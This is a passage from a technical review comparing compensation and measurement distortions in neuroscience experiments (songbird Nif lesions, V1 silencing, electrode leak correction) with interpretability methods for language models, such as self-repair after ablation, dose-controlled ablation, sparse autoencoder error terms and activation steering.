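*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the opposite error in rats and songbirds. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, a skill that survives the permanent loss of motor cortex. Yet when the experimenters silenced part of the motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that activates receptors for GABA, the rats' timing and paw movements deteriorated badly. In one rat that had both treatments, the drug disrupted the skill, but ten days after the experimenters destroyed its motor cortex, the rat performed normally. The drug reached much less tissue than the lesions removed, so the size of the silenced area cannot explain why the drug did more harm.

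In zebra finches, the experimenters targeted Nif, a nucleus that excites HVC, which probably generates the timing of the song. Injecting muscimol into Nif reduced adult song to something like the babbling of young birds. Injecting it slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, did not affect the song, so the drug probably did not disrupt song by leaking into HVC. But after the experimenters destroyed Nif, birds sang normally when they resumed singing two days later.

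To see what happened during those two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four of 11 birds whose lesions removed more than 80 per cent of Nif, HVC's spontaneous activity dropped immediately and recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. Their song was reliably back to normal by the second day. By the third day, HVC's activity during song differed from its old pattern by no more than the normal drift in recordings. Across birds, larger lesions caused larger changes in HVC, which suggests that the changes came from the lost input and not from the electric current used to make the lesion.

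Nif evidently did not supply the song, but its loss could still have stopped HVC from producing it. As a simplified example, suppose an HVC neuron fires when its inputs raise its voltage by 8 mV. The previous neuron in the song sequence contributes 6 mV and Nif contributes 4 mV. Without Nif, the neuron stays silent and the sequence breaks. If the neuron later lowers its threshold to 5 mV, the previous neuron's input is enough to make it fire, and the sequence runs again.

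Neuroscientists call this kind of adjustment homeostatic, because it returns a neuron's activity towards its usual level. In Otchy and colleagues' computer model of HVC, the song recovered whether the neurons lowered their thresholds, increased their electrical resistance or strengthened their synapses. The recordings fit this explanation but do not show which of these changes, if any, took place in the birds. Practice is a less likely explanation, because the birds with lesions on both sides had recovered before they sang again, and in the birds with one-sided lesions, the timing of HVC's activity recovered mostly overnight.

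The kind of disturbance matters as well. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* describes aiming 200-millisecond flashes of light at Nif's connections in HVC, where the birds had light-sensitive channels. The flashes did not disrupt song in any of the four birds, although light did change HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds. Muscimol acts for hours, so it may disturb HVC in ways that a brief flash does not.

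### Rerouting in moments and recovery over days

Some compensation is too fast to depend on homeostatic change. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) silenced a large part of the premotor cortex on one side of the brain in mice preparing to move. The detailed activity that drives the specific upcoming movement quickly returned. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) describes a more local response. When experimenters silenced the 6 per cent of cells in one part of the hippocampus that had been active where a mouse received cocaine, a separate group of previously quiet cells became active in real time.

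An animal can also learn to do a task with a different part of its brain. After several days, this may look the same as homeostatic recovery. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, developed a way to tell the two apart. They call an area instructive if it supplies information that the task uses, and permissive if it only keeps other areas working. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the primary visual cortex, V1, in three stages:

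1. *Brief silencing.* With V1 silenced on a third of trials, the mice performed much worse on those trials.
2. *Sustained silencing.* With V1 silenced throughout each daily session, they were no longer significantly worse than normal by the first full day.
3. *Brief silencing again.* When the experimenters returned to silencing V1 on a third of trials, the deficit came back the same day.

If V1 were permissive and the areas that depend on it had adjusted, brief silencing should have had little effect in the third stage. Those areas might have adjusted back between sessions, when V1 was working normally, but then the mice should have started each sustained session badly, and they did not. Quintana and colleagues conclude that the mice normally rely on V1 and switch to other areas when it is unavailable.

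The light reduced V1's firing by about 76 per cent during sustained silencing, so the mice might instead have learned to use the remaining activity. Other mice recovered much of their ability after losing V1 permanently, which makes a switch to other areas more plausible. But lesions may trigger compensation that silencing does not. Quintana and colleagues cite a study in which mice could do a hearing task again within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but not when experimenters silenced it for the same length of time.

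Behaviour can recover without the original mechanism recovering. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, experimenters permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult songbirds. This severely disrupted their song for 30 to 90 days. The song then returned almost to its original form, but some of HVC's activity remained abnormal.

### Self-repair in language models

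A language model's weights are fixed during a run, so any compensation for an ablation has to come from how later layers process the altered activations. Researchers detect this compensation by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds to the output with every other component held fixed, while the total effect also includes the response of later components. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

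*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the model's preferred answer. Later MLPs, which had been lowering that answer's logit, lowered it less. Together these responses restored about 70 per cent of the loss in the middle layers, where they were strongest. The model showed this self-repair even though it had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. An earlier hypothesis had attributed self-repair to dropout.

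McGrath and colleagues used two toy circuits to illustrate how such responses could arise. In one, a later component always subtracts what an earlier one adds. In the other, a backup does nothing until the earlier component fails. A numerical version shows how similar they can look. In both cases an attention layer adds 10 logits:

| Later component | Its output before ablation | Its output after ablation | Model's total before | Model's total after |
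|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always subtracts 70% of what the layer adds | −7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

Ablation lowers the total by 3 in both cases, so the rest of the system appears to have repaired 7 of the 10 lost logits. But the first component follows the same rule throughout, and the total recovers only because that component stops opposing the ablated one. Measuring each component's output before the ablation distinguishes the two cases.

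Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the evidence to individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. They found that self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. They thought a single explanation was unlikely. Normalisation contributed to the repair, perhaps about 30 per cent of it, and so did a small set of MLP neurons, which differed between prompts.

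Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, and dividing by a smaller number makes all the logits larger. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and ablation enlarges all the logits by 2 per cent. The new logit is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or MLP has changed its output.

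### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair looks irregular partly because ablation changes a component by a different amount on each prompt. They asked models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in only one fact.

Let a be a neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

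λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, a dose of 0 moves it halfway to the partner's value, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value. Ahmad and colleagues treat doses between −1 and 1 as the natural window for that pair.

If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4, and the contrast is −4 for the true statement and +4 for the false one.

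| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

On the true statement, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which pushes the activation past its value for the false statement and outside the natural window, rather than removing the neuron's signal. On the false statement, zero ablation exaggerates the signal. If the average over the whole dataset is 5, mean ablation gives the true statement a dose of +0.5, which leaves half of its signal in place.

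Replacing the neuron's activation with any fixed value makes it identical on both statements, so the neuron can no longer distinguish them, but only a value of 4 does this without favouring one answer. The dose is also very sensitive to the contrast between the two activations. If they were 4.4 and 3.6, replacing them with the same average of 5 would give the true statement a dose of +2.5. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. If the replacement is instead the neuron's activation on a randomly chosen statement, the dose depends on which kind of statement is chosen. A statement of the same kind gives a dose near 1, which changes almost nothing, while one of the opposite kind gives a dose near −1.

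To control the dose, Ahmad and colleagues moved the activation a chosen fraction of the way to its partner's value. This is the conductance formula from earlier with the partner's value as E and k = (1 − λ)/2. A dose of 0.5 moves the activation a quarter of the way, from 6 to 5.

### Measuring a later neuron at each dose

Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each, they found a core of one or two neurons responsible for 53 to 57 per cent of the model's ability to separate true from false statements. They then measured how later components responded to the core, using one intervention nested inside another:

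1. Set the core to the chosen dose on both the statement and its partner. In the example, a dose of 0.5 gives activations of 5 and 3.
2. Record the margin, which is the average logit for the right answer minus the average for the wrong one.
3. Repeat the run with the core still at that dose, but replace a later neuron's activation with its value from the partner's dosed run.
4. Subtract the second margin from the first. A positive result means that the later neuron supports the right answer at that dose, and a negative result means that it opposes it.

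The core has the same dose in both runs, so its own effect on the margin cancels out. The difference between the runs is therefore the later neuron's total effect, including its effects through the components after it.

Within the natural window, this contribution approximately followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is the slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a positive slope a relay, because it passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative slope a counterweight, because it opposes that signal. Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. This ratio may not hold for the models as a whole, because the researchers selected components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

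One counterweight in Gemma contributed −2.1 logits in the unaltered model and +1.1 at a dose of −1, with the results for true and false statements added together. A neuron that always opposes the core would change sign this way, because opposing the core's reversed signal supports the original answer. So the sign change alone doesn't show that the neuron changed its behavior to restore the answer.

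A model's weights also gave some indication of which components would respond. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment did not predict the slope's sign.

### Was the opposition there before the ablation?

The best evidence for Ahmad and colleagues' account is that many of the components that appeared to compensate after an intervention were already opposing the right answer in the unaltered models. One counterweight in Qwen contributed −5.7 logits before any intervention. In GPT-2 Small, they could test ten attention heads on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Seven also followed the straight-line law, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier researchers had described some heads in the circuit for this task as backups.

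The evidence for a straight line is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was at most 9 per cent of the component's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well.

Even a backup with a sharp switch could pass this test. Suppose it contributes nothing between doses of 1 and 0, then rises steadily to 1 at a dose of −1. A line fitted to the same three doses predicts 0.08 at a dose of 0.5, where the true value is 0, and 0.58 at a dose of −0.5, where the true value is 0.5. Both errors are about 8 per cent of the range, and the line explains 89 per cent of the variation across these two doses. Comparing the slopes on either side of the midpoint would be more informative. A counterweight that follows the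 law has the same slope on both sides, but this backup has a slope of 0 above the midpoint and −1 below it.

Several components in Llama contributed almost nothing in the unaltered model but supported the answer after the intervention. The law can explain this if a component's own contribution happens to cancel the part that comes from the core. A real backup would produce the same two measurements. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results do not rule out components that become active only under ablation.

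Their results also do not directly overturn Rushing and Nanda's. Random doses would make self-repair look noisy, but nobody has shown how much of the noise in ordinary text comes from random doses. Ahmad and colleagues tested only two narrow tasks, each with a one-word answer, and mostly individual neurons. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response, while Rushing and Nanda estimated perhaps 30 per cent. However, the interventions differed. Replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text tends to shorten the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's activation with its partner's does not necessarily do so.

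Existing opposition is therefore an established cause of apparent self-repair, and it fits the MLP part of the Hydra effect well. The evidence does not show that it is the only cause.

### What fixed weights change

In a network with fixed weights, temporary silencing and permanent damage are the same intervention. An ablation has the same effect on the hundredth run as on the first, so there is no homeostatic recovery to wait for. The distinction matters again if someone trains the ablated model further, because the model can then learn another way to do the task.

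The comparison that Hu and colleagues draw between songbirds and self-repair is limited because the two differ in both effect and speed. Silencing Nif made the area look necessary for singing, although the bird could eventually sing without it after hours or days of recovery. Self-repair happens within a single run and makes a component look less important than it is.

The immediate effects do carry over to artificial networks, including the disturbance of other parts. A component may supply later layers with a steady input that they need, even if variation in that input carries no information about the task. Zero ablation removes both the steady input and the variation, much as muscimol removed all of Nif's input to HVC. A researcher can separate the two by replacing the component's activation with its values from other prompts, which keeps it near its usual level. If zero ablation destroys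 the behaviour and these replacements do not, the component is probably permissive in Quintana and colleagues' sense. Neuroscientists have no simple way to make a brain area repeat its activity from another moment, though they can sometimes use feedback to keep its overall firing steady.

### Checking an ablation for compensation

A researcher can start by measuring a component's direct effect in the unaltered model and the total effect of ablating it. A large gap between the two is a reason to examine later components before and after the ablation. A component that was already opposing the answer before the ablation is probably a counterweight, while one that was doing nothing may be a backup. The lack of a gap is only weak evidence against compensation, because later components can respond in opposite directions and cancel out. McGrath and colleagues also found that early layers have almost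 no direct effect, even though ablating them does a lot of damage. The nested method is more useful for these layers because it measures total effects.

Researchers should calculate the dose for every prompt, whatever kind of ablation they use. Doses can be extreme for prompt pairs with a very small contrast, so researchers should set a minimum contrast in advance or report those pairs separately. A series such as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.5 and −1 includes several points in the range where a counterweight has already begun to change but a backup may still be inactive.

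Joint ablations can reveal components that cover for each other. If L is the amount by which an ablation lowers the margin, the interaction between components A and B is

interaction = L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)

Three invented cases show how to interpret it:

| Relationship | L(A) | L(B) | L(A and B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B cover for each other | 1 | 1 | 8 | +6 |
| A and B contribute separately | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
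| A works only through B, and B only on A's signal | 8 | 8 | 8 | −8 |

How the effects of altering two neurons combine can depend on the model and the dose. When Ahmad and colleagues altered both core neurons in Mistral at low doses, later components responded by more than the sum of their responses to each neuron alone. In Gemma, fully swapping both neurons produced an average response of 0.43, slightly less than the sum of 0.34 and 0.13 from swapping each separately.

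Testing every pair is rarely practical, since a model with 40 layers of 32 attention heads has 818,560 pairs. It takes less compute to ablate A first and then look for components whose ablation does more damage than it did with A intact. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Gong and colleagues that finds backups this way.

Ablating more components also disturbs the model more, and the monkeys' memory deficits show that the damage from a joint lesion can have another cause. A useful control is to ablate A together with randomly chosen components from B's layer, changing each by a similar amount. If those pairs do as much damage as A and B together, the joint ablation is not evidence that B was compensating for A.

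## Correcting distortions that the method introduces

Electrophysiologists also use "compensation" for an experimenter's adjustment to cancel a distortion caused by the equipment, but "correction" is a clearer name. An electrode can change a cell enough to stop the behaviour under study, and some tools for reading a language model's activations also change its output.

### A neuron that stopped bursting

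Leech heart interneurons help time the animal's heartbeat. They naturally *burst*, which means they alternate between rapid spiking and silence. *Propensity for Bistability of Bursting and Silence in the Leech Heart Interneuron* reports that when a drug isolates one of these neurons from its partners, the neuron bursts if the electrode records from outside, but spikes steadily if a sharp electrode pierces it. This is probably because ions leak through the membrane where the electrode enters, which adds a conductance that the cell does not normally have.

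Prinz and colleagues describe an experiment that used the dynamic clamp to cancel this leak. The computer simulated a conductance of −6 nanosiemens with a reversal potential of 0 mV. At −50 mV, a real leak of 6 nanosiemens lets 300 picoamperes into the cell, and the simulated conductance removes the same amount. At −40 mV, both currents shrink to 240 picoamperes and still cancel. A constant current would have cancelled the leak at only one voltage.

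The neuron began to burst once the experimenters switched on the negative leak. The recordings from outside the cell make this result much more convincing, because they show independently that isolated neurons burst naturally. They do not show that −6 nanosiemens exactly matched the damage. *Bursting Dynamics Based on the Persistent Na+ and Na+/K+ Pump Currents* reports that pierced neurons also resumed bursting when the experimenters left the leak from piercing in place and added a small sodium current and a small pump current. Natural behaviour can therefore return even if the correction is not the exact opposite of the distortion.

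### Leak around a patch electrode

A patch electrode causes a similar problem without piercing the cell. The experimenter presses a glass pipette against the membrane until the two stick together, then opens the membrane under the tip. Some current escapes through the seal between glass and membrane. Many laboratories accept a seal with a resistance above one gigaohm (GΩ), which is a conductance below one nanosiemens.

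Clark, Clerx and colleagues (2023), in *Leak current, even with gigaohm seals, can cause misinterpretation*, showed that this threshold is too low for heart cells grown from stem cells. At −80 mV, a 1 GΩ seal lets in 80 picoamperes. Their cells had an average capacitance of 50 picofarads, so the leak comes to 1.6 pA/pF, which is more than the 1.2 pA/pF that the synthetic IK1 described earlier passes in the opposite direction at the same voltage. In an adult heart cell of 153 picofarads, the same leak is about 0.5 pA/pF.

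In one model of a stem-cell-derived heart cell, the beat shrank to a small oscillation when the seal resistance was below 3 GΩ and stopped when it was below 2 GΩ. Leak shortened the action potentials in this model but lengthened them in another, so no standard adjustment can be applied to a finished recording. The experimenter has to correct for the leak during the experiment, which requires knowing the seal resistance.

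Before opening the membrane, the experimenter can measure it with a small voltage step. Afterwards, the current from the same step flows through both the seal and the cell:

1/R_in = 1/R_m + 1/R_seal

Here R_in is the measured resistance and R_m that of the cell's membrane. One measurement cannot determine two unknowns. Clark and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty by simulating a cell with a seal of exactly 1 GΩ and stepping the voltage from −80 to −75 mV. They varied a current called If, which differs widely between real cells. The seal passes 5 picoamperes less inward current after the step, so the recorded current should change by 5 picoamperes if the cell contributes nothing. The first two columns of figures below follow from their estimates:

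| If in the simulated cell | Total change in current | Change due to the cell | Estimated seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 pA | −2.5 pA | 2.03 GΩ |
| Normal for the model | 3.3 pA | −1.7 pA | 1.50 GΩ |
| Double | 4.3 pA | −0.7 pA | 1.16 GΩ |

The cell's own channels partly offset the change through the seal, which makes the seal look better than it is. The last estimate is close only by coincidence. In a cell with different channels, doubling If could make the estimate worse.

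It is also unsafe to rely on the seal resistance measured before the membrane was opened. Clark and colleagues measured R_in twice in each of 37 living cells, up to ten minutes apart, and it typically rose or fell by 20 per cent. They propose combining the seal resistance measured before opening with R_in measured afterwards. If the seal is 2 GΩ beforehand and R_in is 1.5 GΩ just after opening, the membrane's resistance must be 6 GΩ. If R_in later falls to 1.2 GΩ, the seal has dropped to 1.5 GΩ. This works only if opening the membrane leaves the seal intact and the membrane's resistance stays constant, and they cannot guarantee either.

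### Why it is safer to correct too little

Clark and colleagues recommend cancelling only part of the leak, for example 70 per cent, because the estimate is uncertain. Too much correction pushes the voltage too low and prolongs the early part of the action potential.

The passive-cell formula shows why over-correcting for the leak causes a larger error than under-correcting by the same amount. Take a cell with a conductance of 1 nanosiemens that would rest at −80 mV, and a seal that adds a leak of 1 nanosiemens. Without correction, the cell rests at −40 mV. Cancelling 70 per cent of the leak brings it to −62 mV, which is 18 mV too high. Cancelling 130 per cent brings it to −114 mV, which is 34 mV too low. Over-correction cancels some of the cell's own conductance as well as the leak, so each further increase shifts the voltage more. At 200 per cent, the net conductance is zero and the cell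 has no resting voltage.

A 70 per cent correction over-corrects only if the estimated seal resistance is less than 70 per cent of the true resistance. In the simulated cell, every estimate was too high, so a nominal 70 per cent correction would have cancelled only 34 to 60 per cent of the real leak. Clark and colleagues did not try the correction on living cells, but they cite experimenters who used it on heart cells from newborn mice.

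An uncorrected leak can also be mistaken for a property of the cell when researchers fit a model to a recording. Clark and colleagues simulated a cell with a 5 GΩ seal, then fitted a model without any leak to its action potentials, adjusting only two background currents. The best fit had seven times the original background sodium conductance. They suspect that published models of these cells already contain this kind of error.

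### An electrode that records its own current

In dynamic clamp, a single electrode often has to both measure the cell's voltage and inject current. The injected current causes a voltage drop across the electrode, and the amplifier records this drop along with the cell's voltage. One nanoampere through a 20-megaohm electrode produces an error of 20 mV.

Under current clamp, this error would only spoil the recording. Under dynamic clamp, the computer uses the wrong voltage to calculate the next current, which creates the next error. In a simplified loop where the electrode settles within each cycle and the cell's voltage barely moves, every cycle multiplies the error by −g × R, where g is the simulated conductance and R is the electrode's resistance. With 60 nanosiemens and 20 megaohms, the factor is −1.2. An error of 1 mV becomes −1.2 mV, then 1.44 mV, and the voltage oscillates more and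 more widely. Compensating for 90 per cent of the electrode's resistance reduces the factor to −0.12, so the error shrinks with each cycle.

The traditional remedy is a second electrode that only records, but many mammalian neurons are too small for two. Another is *bridge balance*, in which the amplifier subtracts a voltage calculated from a simple circuit model of the electrode. Samu, Marra and colleagues (2012), in *Single electrode dynamic clamp with StdpC*, tested a more detailed method called active electrode compensation. It has three steps:

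1. *Calibrate.* With the electrode in the cell, inject a small random current for four or five seconds and record the voltage.
2. *Separate.* Split the response into a fast part, due to the electrode, and a slow part, due to the membrane. The electrode has to be at least ten times faster than the membrane.
3. *Subtract.* In every cycle, use the recent injected currents to predict the electrode's contribution, and remove it from the measured voltage.

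Samu and colleagues checked the method in large snail neurons, which have room for a second, independent electrode. With a simulated connection of 100 nanosiemens, the corrected voltage was almost identical to the voltage recorded by the second electrode. With bridge balance, artefacts were visible at 50 nanosiemens, and oscillations ruined the experiment at about 60. No second electrode was available in rat neurons, so confidence in the method there depends partly on the snail tests. The correction can also become inaccurate during an experiment, because the electrode's properties drift after calibration.

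### Reconstruction error in a language model

Overwriting an activation requires no electrode, but some tools for interpreting activations do distort them. One is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation from learned features, as described earlier. Each feature is a direction, and the autoencoder uses only a few of them at a time. Ideally each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ for each feature direction dᵢ, mostly zero, and adds up the results:

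x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector. The reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, and replacing x with x̂ usually makes the model's predictions worse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 gave it the loss (prediction error) of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on a measure that takes setting the activation to zero as its worst case. Zeroing does so much damage that almost anything looks good beside it.

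The usual correction is to store the error, e = x − x̂, where x is the real activation and x̂ is its reconstruction, and add it back. Since x̂ + e = x, the model's output is exactly the same as it was without the reconstruction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 425,984 features in total. If a researcher then ablates a feature with direction d and strength 3, the model receives x − 3d, which differs from the real activation only by the removed feature.

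Like the negative leak, the error term cancels a distortion at every moment. But a leak is purely an artefact, while the error term may also contain information that the model uses and the autoencoder failed to learn. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of its size. The paper suggests that the rest may be different in kind and may include errors that the autoencoder introduces.

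Preliminary experiments in *What is the functional role of SAE errors* suggest that the hidden information can matter. Gemma-2 2B had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers kept the most important features and replaced other parts, including error terms, with their averages. Replacing the error terms in the residual stream did far more harm than replacing those of the MLPs and attention layers. The errors probably carried information about the sentence, because copying in error terms from a sentence that needed the other verb form raised that form's logit. The harm from replacing them would not be enough to show this, since it could also mean that the reconstructions were unnatural inputs for later layers.

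A researcher who uses autoencoders at several layers must also choose whether to recompute the error terms in later layers after an intervention. Ablating a feature in layer 5 changes the activation in layer 10, so the error stored there no longer equals the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. Recomputing the error fixes this, but part of the ablation's effect can then pass through the unlabelled error term. Keeping the old error blocks that route but leaves layer 10 with a combination of reconstruction and error that may never occur naturally.

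### Comparing the error with random noise

In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing x with its reconstruction x̂ changed GPT-2's predictions significantly more than moving x the same distance in a random direction, and he called the reconstruction errors pathological. If the errors were harmless noise, the two changes should do about the same damage.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the test in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Because purely random directions are a weak comparison, they added two harder ones: the difference between two real activations, and the difference between two random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations. Both were scaled to the same length as the reconstruction error. These perturbations did roughly as much damage as the reconstructions. The match was close in layer 6 and less consistent in other layers.

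The result shows that reconstruction errors are not unusually harmful for their size, at least in GPT-2 Small. The gap closed because the random errors became more damaging, not because the reconstructions improved, so the model with the autoencoder is no more accurate than before.

More recent research has concentrated on where the error lies. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a few enormous entries cause most of the variation in the activations to lie along one direction. An autoencoder can score well by rebuilding this direction and little else. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

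unexplained share outside it ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

Only about 0.11 per cent of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B lies outside the dominant direction, so the autoencoder explains 99.96 per cent of the total even though it misses 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction.

Delisle and Tan correct the distortion by removing the dominant component before the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards. This reduced the damage to the models' predictions by up to 44 per cent with the same number of active features. Unlike a stored error term, this correction restores only one known direction, so the remaining error can still be inspected.

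Average loss can also conceal a distortion. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions that give lower loss than the original activations. These may be useful in practice, but they still distort the model being explained, much as over-correction is still an error. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee useful features either. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders at the same place in Gemma-3 1B. Reconstruction error had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and −0.01) with how often the features' effects predicted the wrong direction of change in the model's behaviour.

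### Features that belong to the instrument

Delisle and Tan also found a counterpart to the spurious sodium current in the heart-cell models. They ranked features by how much damage ablating each one did, then retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in the second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

A small example explains how this happens. Suppose the dominant component of an activation is (12, 0). The autoencoder could rebuild it with one feature along (1, 0), or with two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 10:

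10 × (0.6, 0.8) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8) = (12, 0)

The second entries cancel in the original activation, but ablating the first feature leaves (6, −8), which has a large second entry. This makes the model's predictions worse, so the feature looks important. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage.

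Adding back the error term would not prevent this, since the ablation still subtracts the same vector from the activation. Penalising large feature strengths during training helps, because splitting a component between two partly aligned features requires larger strengths than using one. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the proportion of top features that recurred from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent and hardly changed reconstruction error. Gemma-2 models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, did not have the problem.

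### How steering changes an activation's size

Adding a steering vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction. Both *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) scale the added vector to a fixed fraction of the activation's length, so that steering strengths are comparable between layers and models.

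Expressing the steering vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length does not replace the standard-deviation units recommended earlier. If an activation has a length of 100 and its projection on the steering direction normally varies with a standard deviation of 2, a vector one-tenth as long as the activation shifts that projection by five standard deviations. If a few massive entries account for most of the activation's length, the fraction may also be a poor measure of how much the other entries change.

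Adding a steering vector can also weaken the activation's original content, because of normalisation. *Angular Steering* explains that models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 rescale the activation to a standard length before each attention or MLP block. Suppose the activation is (0, 10), the steering vector is (10, 0) and the standard length is 10. The sum, (10, 10), is rescaled to (7.1, 7.1), so the block receives the original content at 71 per cent of its strength. An electrode leak similarly weakens a neuron's response to all its other inputs.

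Normalisation can also weaken steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that trained steering vectors worked poorly in layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training a vector to be applied just after the next normalisation step largely restored performance.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that correcting a steered activation by restoring its original length can do harm. They tested seven models on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers could identify these concepts from an activation's direction almost as well as from the whole activation, and hardly at all from its length. The harm suggests that length matters even though it carries little information about these concepts.

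One experiment steered each activation to a chosen cosine similarity γ with the concept direction, then varied only the activation's length. At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20 per cent longer than the original reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. The effect on the concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Length mattered much less at lower strengths, and restoring it made little difference with a fixed steering vector.

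Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has too little capacity left for other information. Normalisation complicates this explanation, because the next block receives the same input whatever the activation's length. But later blocks add their outputs to the unnormalised activation. Suppose the activation starts at right angles to the concept direction. Steering it to γ = 0.7 by addition keeps the original content at full size and makes the activation 1.4 times as long. Restoring the original length shrinks that content to 71 per cent of its size, so the outputs of later blocks are larger relative to it. This could explain the higher perplexity, but the experiment did not test it.

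A single best steering strength may not exist. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified language model that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall as steering gets stronger, and that the peaks differ between prompts. They confirmed the predicted patterns in eleven real models.

### Checking the correction as well as the distortion

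Electrophysiologists under-correct because they cannot measure the seal accurately. A network researcher can compute the reconstruction error or the change in length exactly, so has no similar reason to add back only 70 per cent of an error term.

Measuring the error exactly does not make the correction valid. If an autoencoder outputs zero for every activation, its error term is the whole activation, and adding it back reproduces the model's output perfectly. A perfect match with the error term included is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything.

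A better test is to ablate a feature twice, once with the error term and once without, and compare each result with the same run before the ablation. If the feature matters in only one case, its effect depends on the correction. A second autoencoder trained from a different random start partly serves the same purpose as the second electrode in the snail neurons, though both autoencoders can have the same flaw because of the training method. Patching the feature's direction with values from real prompts, without any reconstruction, depends less on the autoencoder.

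## Testing whether an inserted component can stand in for the original

An inserted component may leave the rest of the system undisturbed and still function differently from the part it replaces. Electrophysiologists check an artificial conductance in three main ways. They compare its effects with those of the real one, they block the real one and try to restore the behaviour with the artificial one, and they build circuits from real and simulated neurons. Each method has a counterpart in research on language models.

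### Matching more than one effect

When Sharp and colleagues compared real and simulated GABA, they measured both the fall in voltage and the response to test pulses. Neither measurement would have been enough alone. In the passive cell with a leak of 10 nanosiemens and a resting voltage of −65 mV, adding 10 nanosiemens with a reversal potential of −75 mV brings the voltage to −70 mV, but so does adding 2 nanosiemens with a reversal potential of −95 mV. The two cases differ in their response to a pulse of −50 picoamperes, which lowers the voltage by a further 2.5 mV with the larger conductance and by 4.2 mV with the smaller one.

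According to Prinz and colleagues, the simulated conductance rose with a time constant of 5 seconds and fell with one of 15 seconds. The experimenters chose those values, so a similar time course is weaker evidence than the similar response to pulses.

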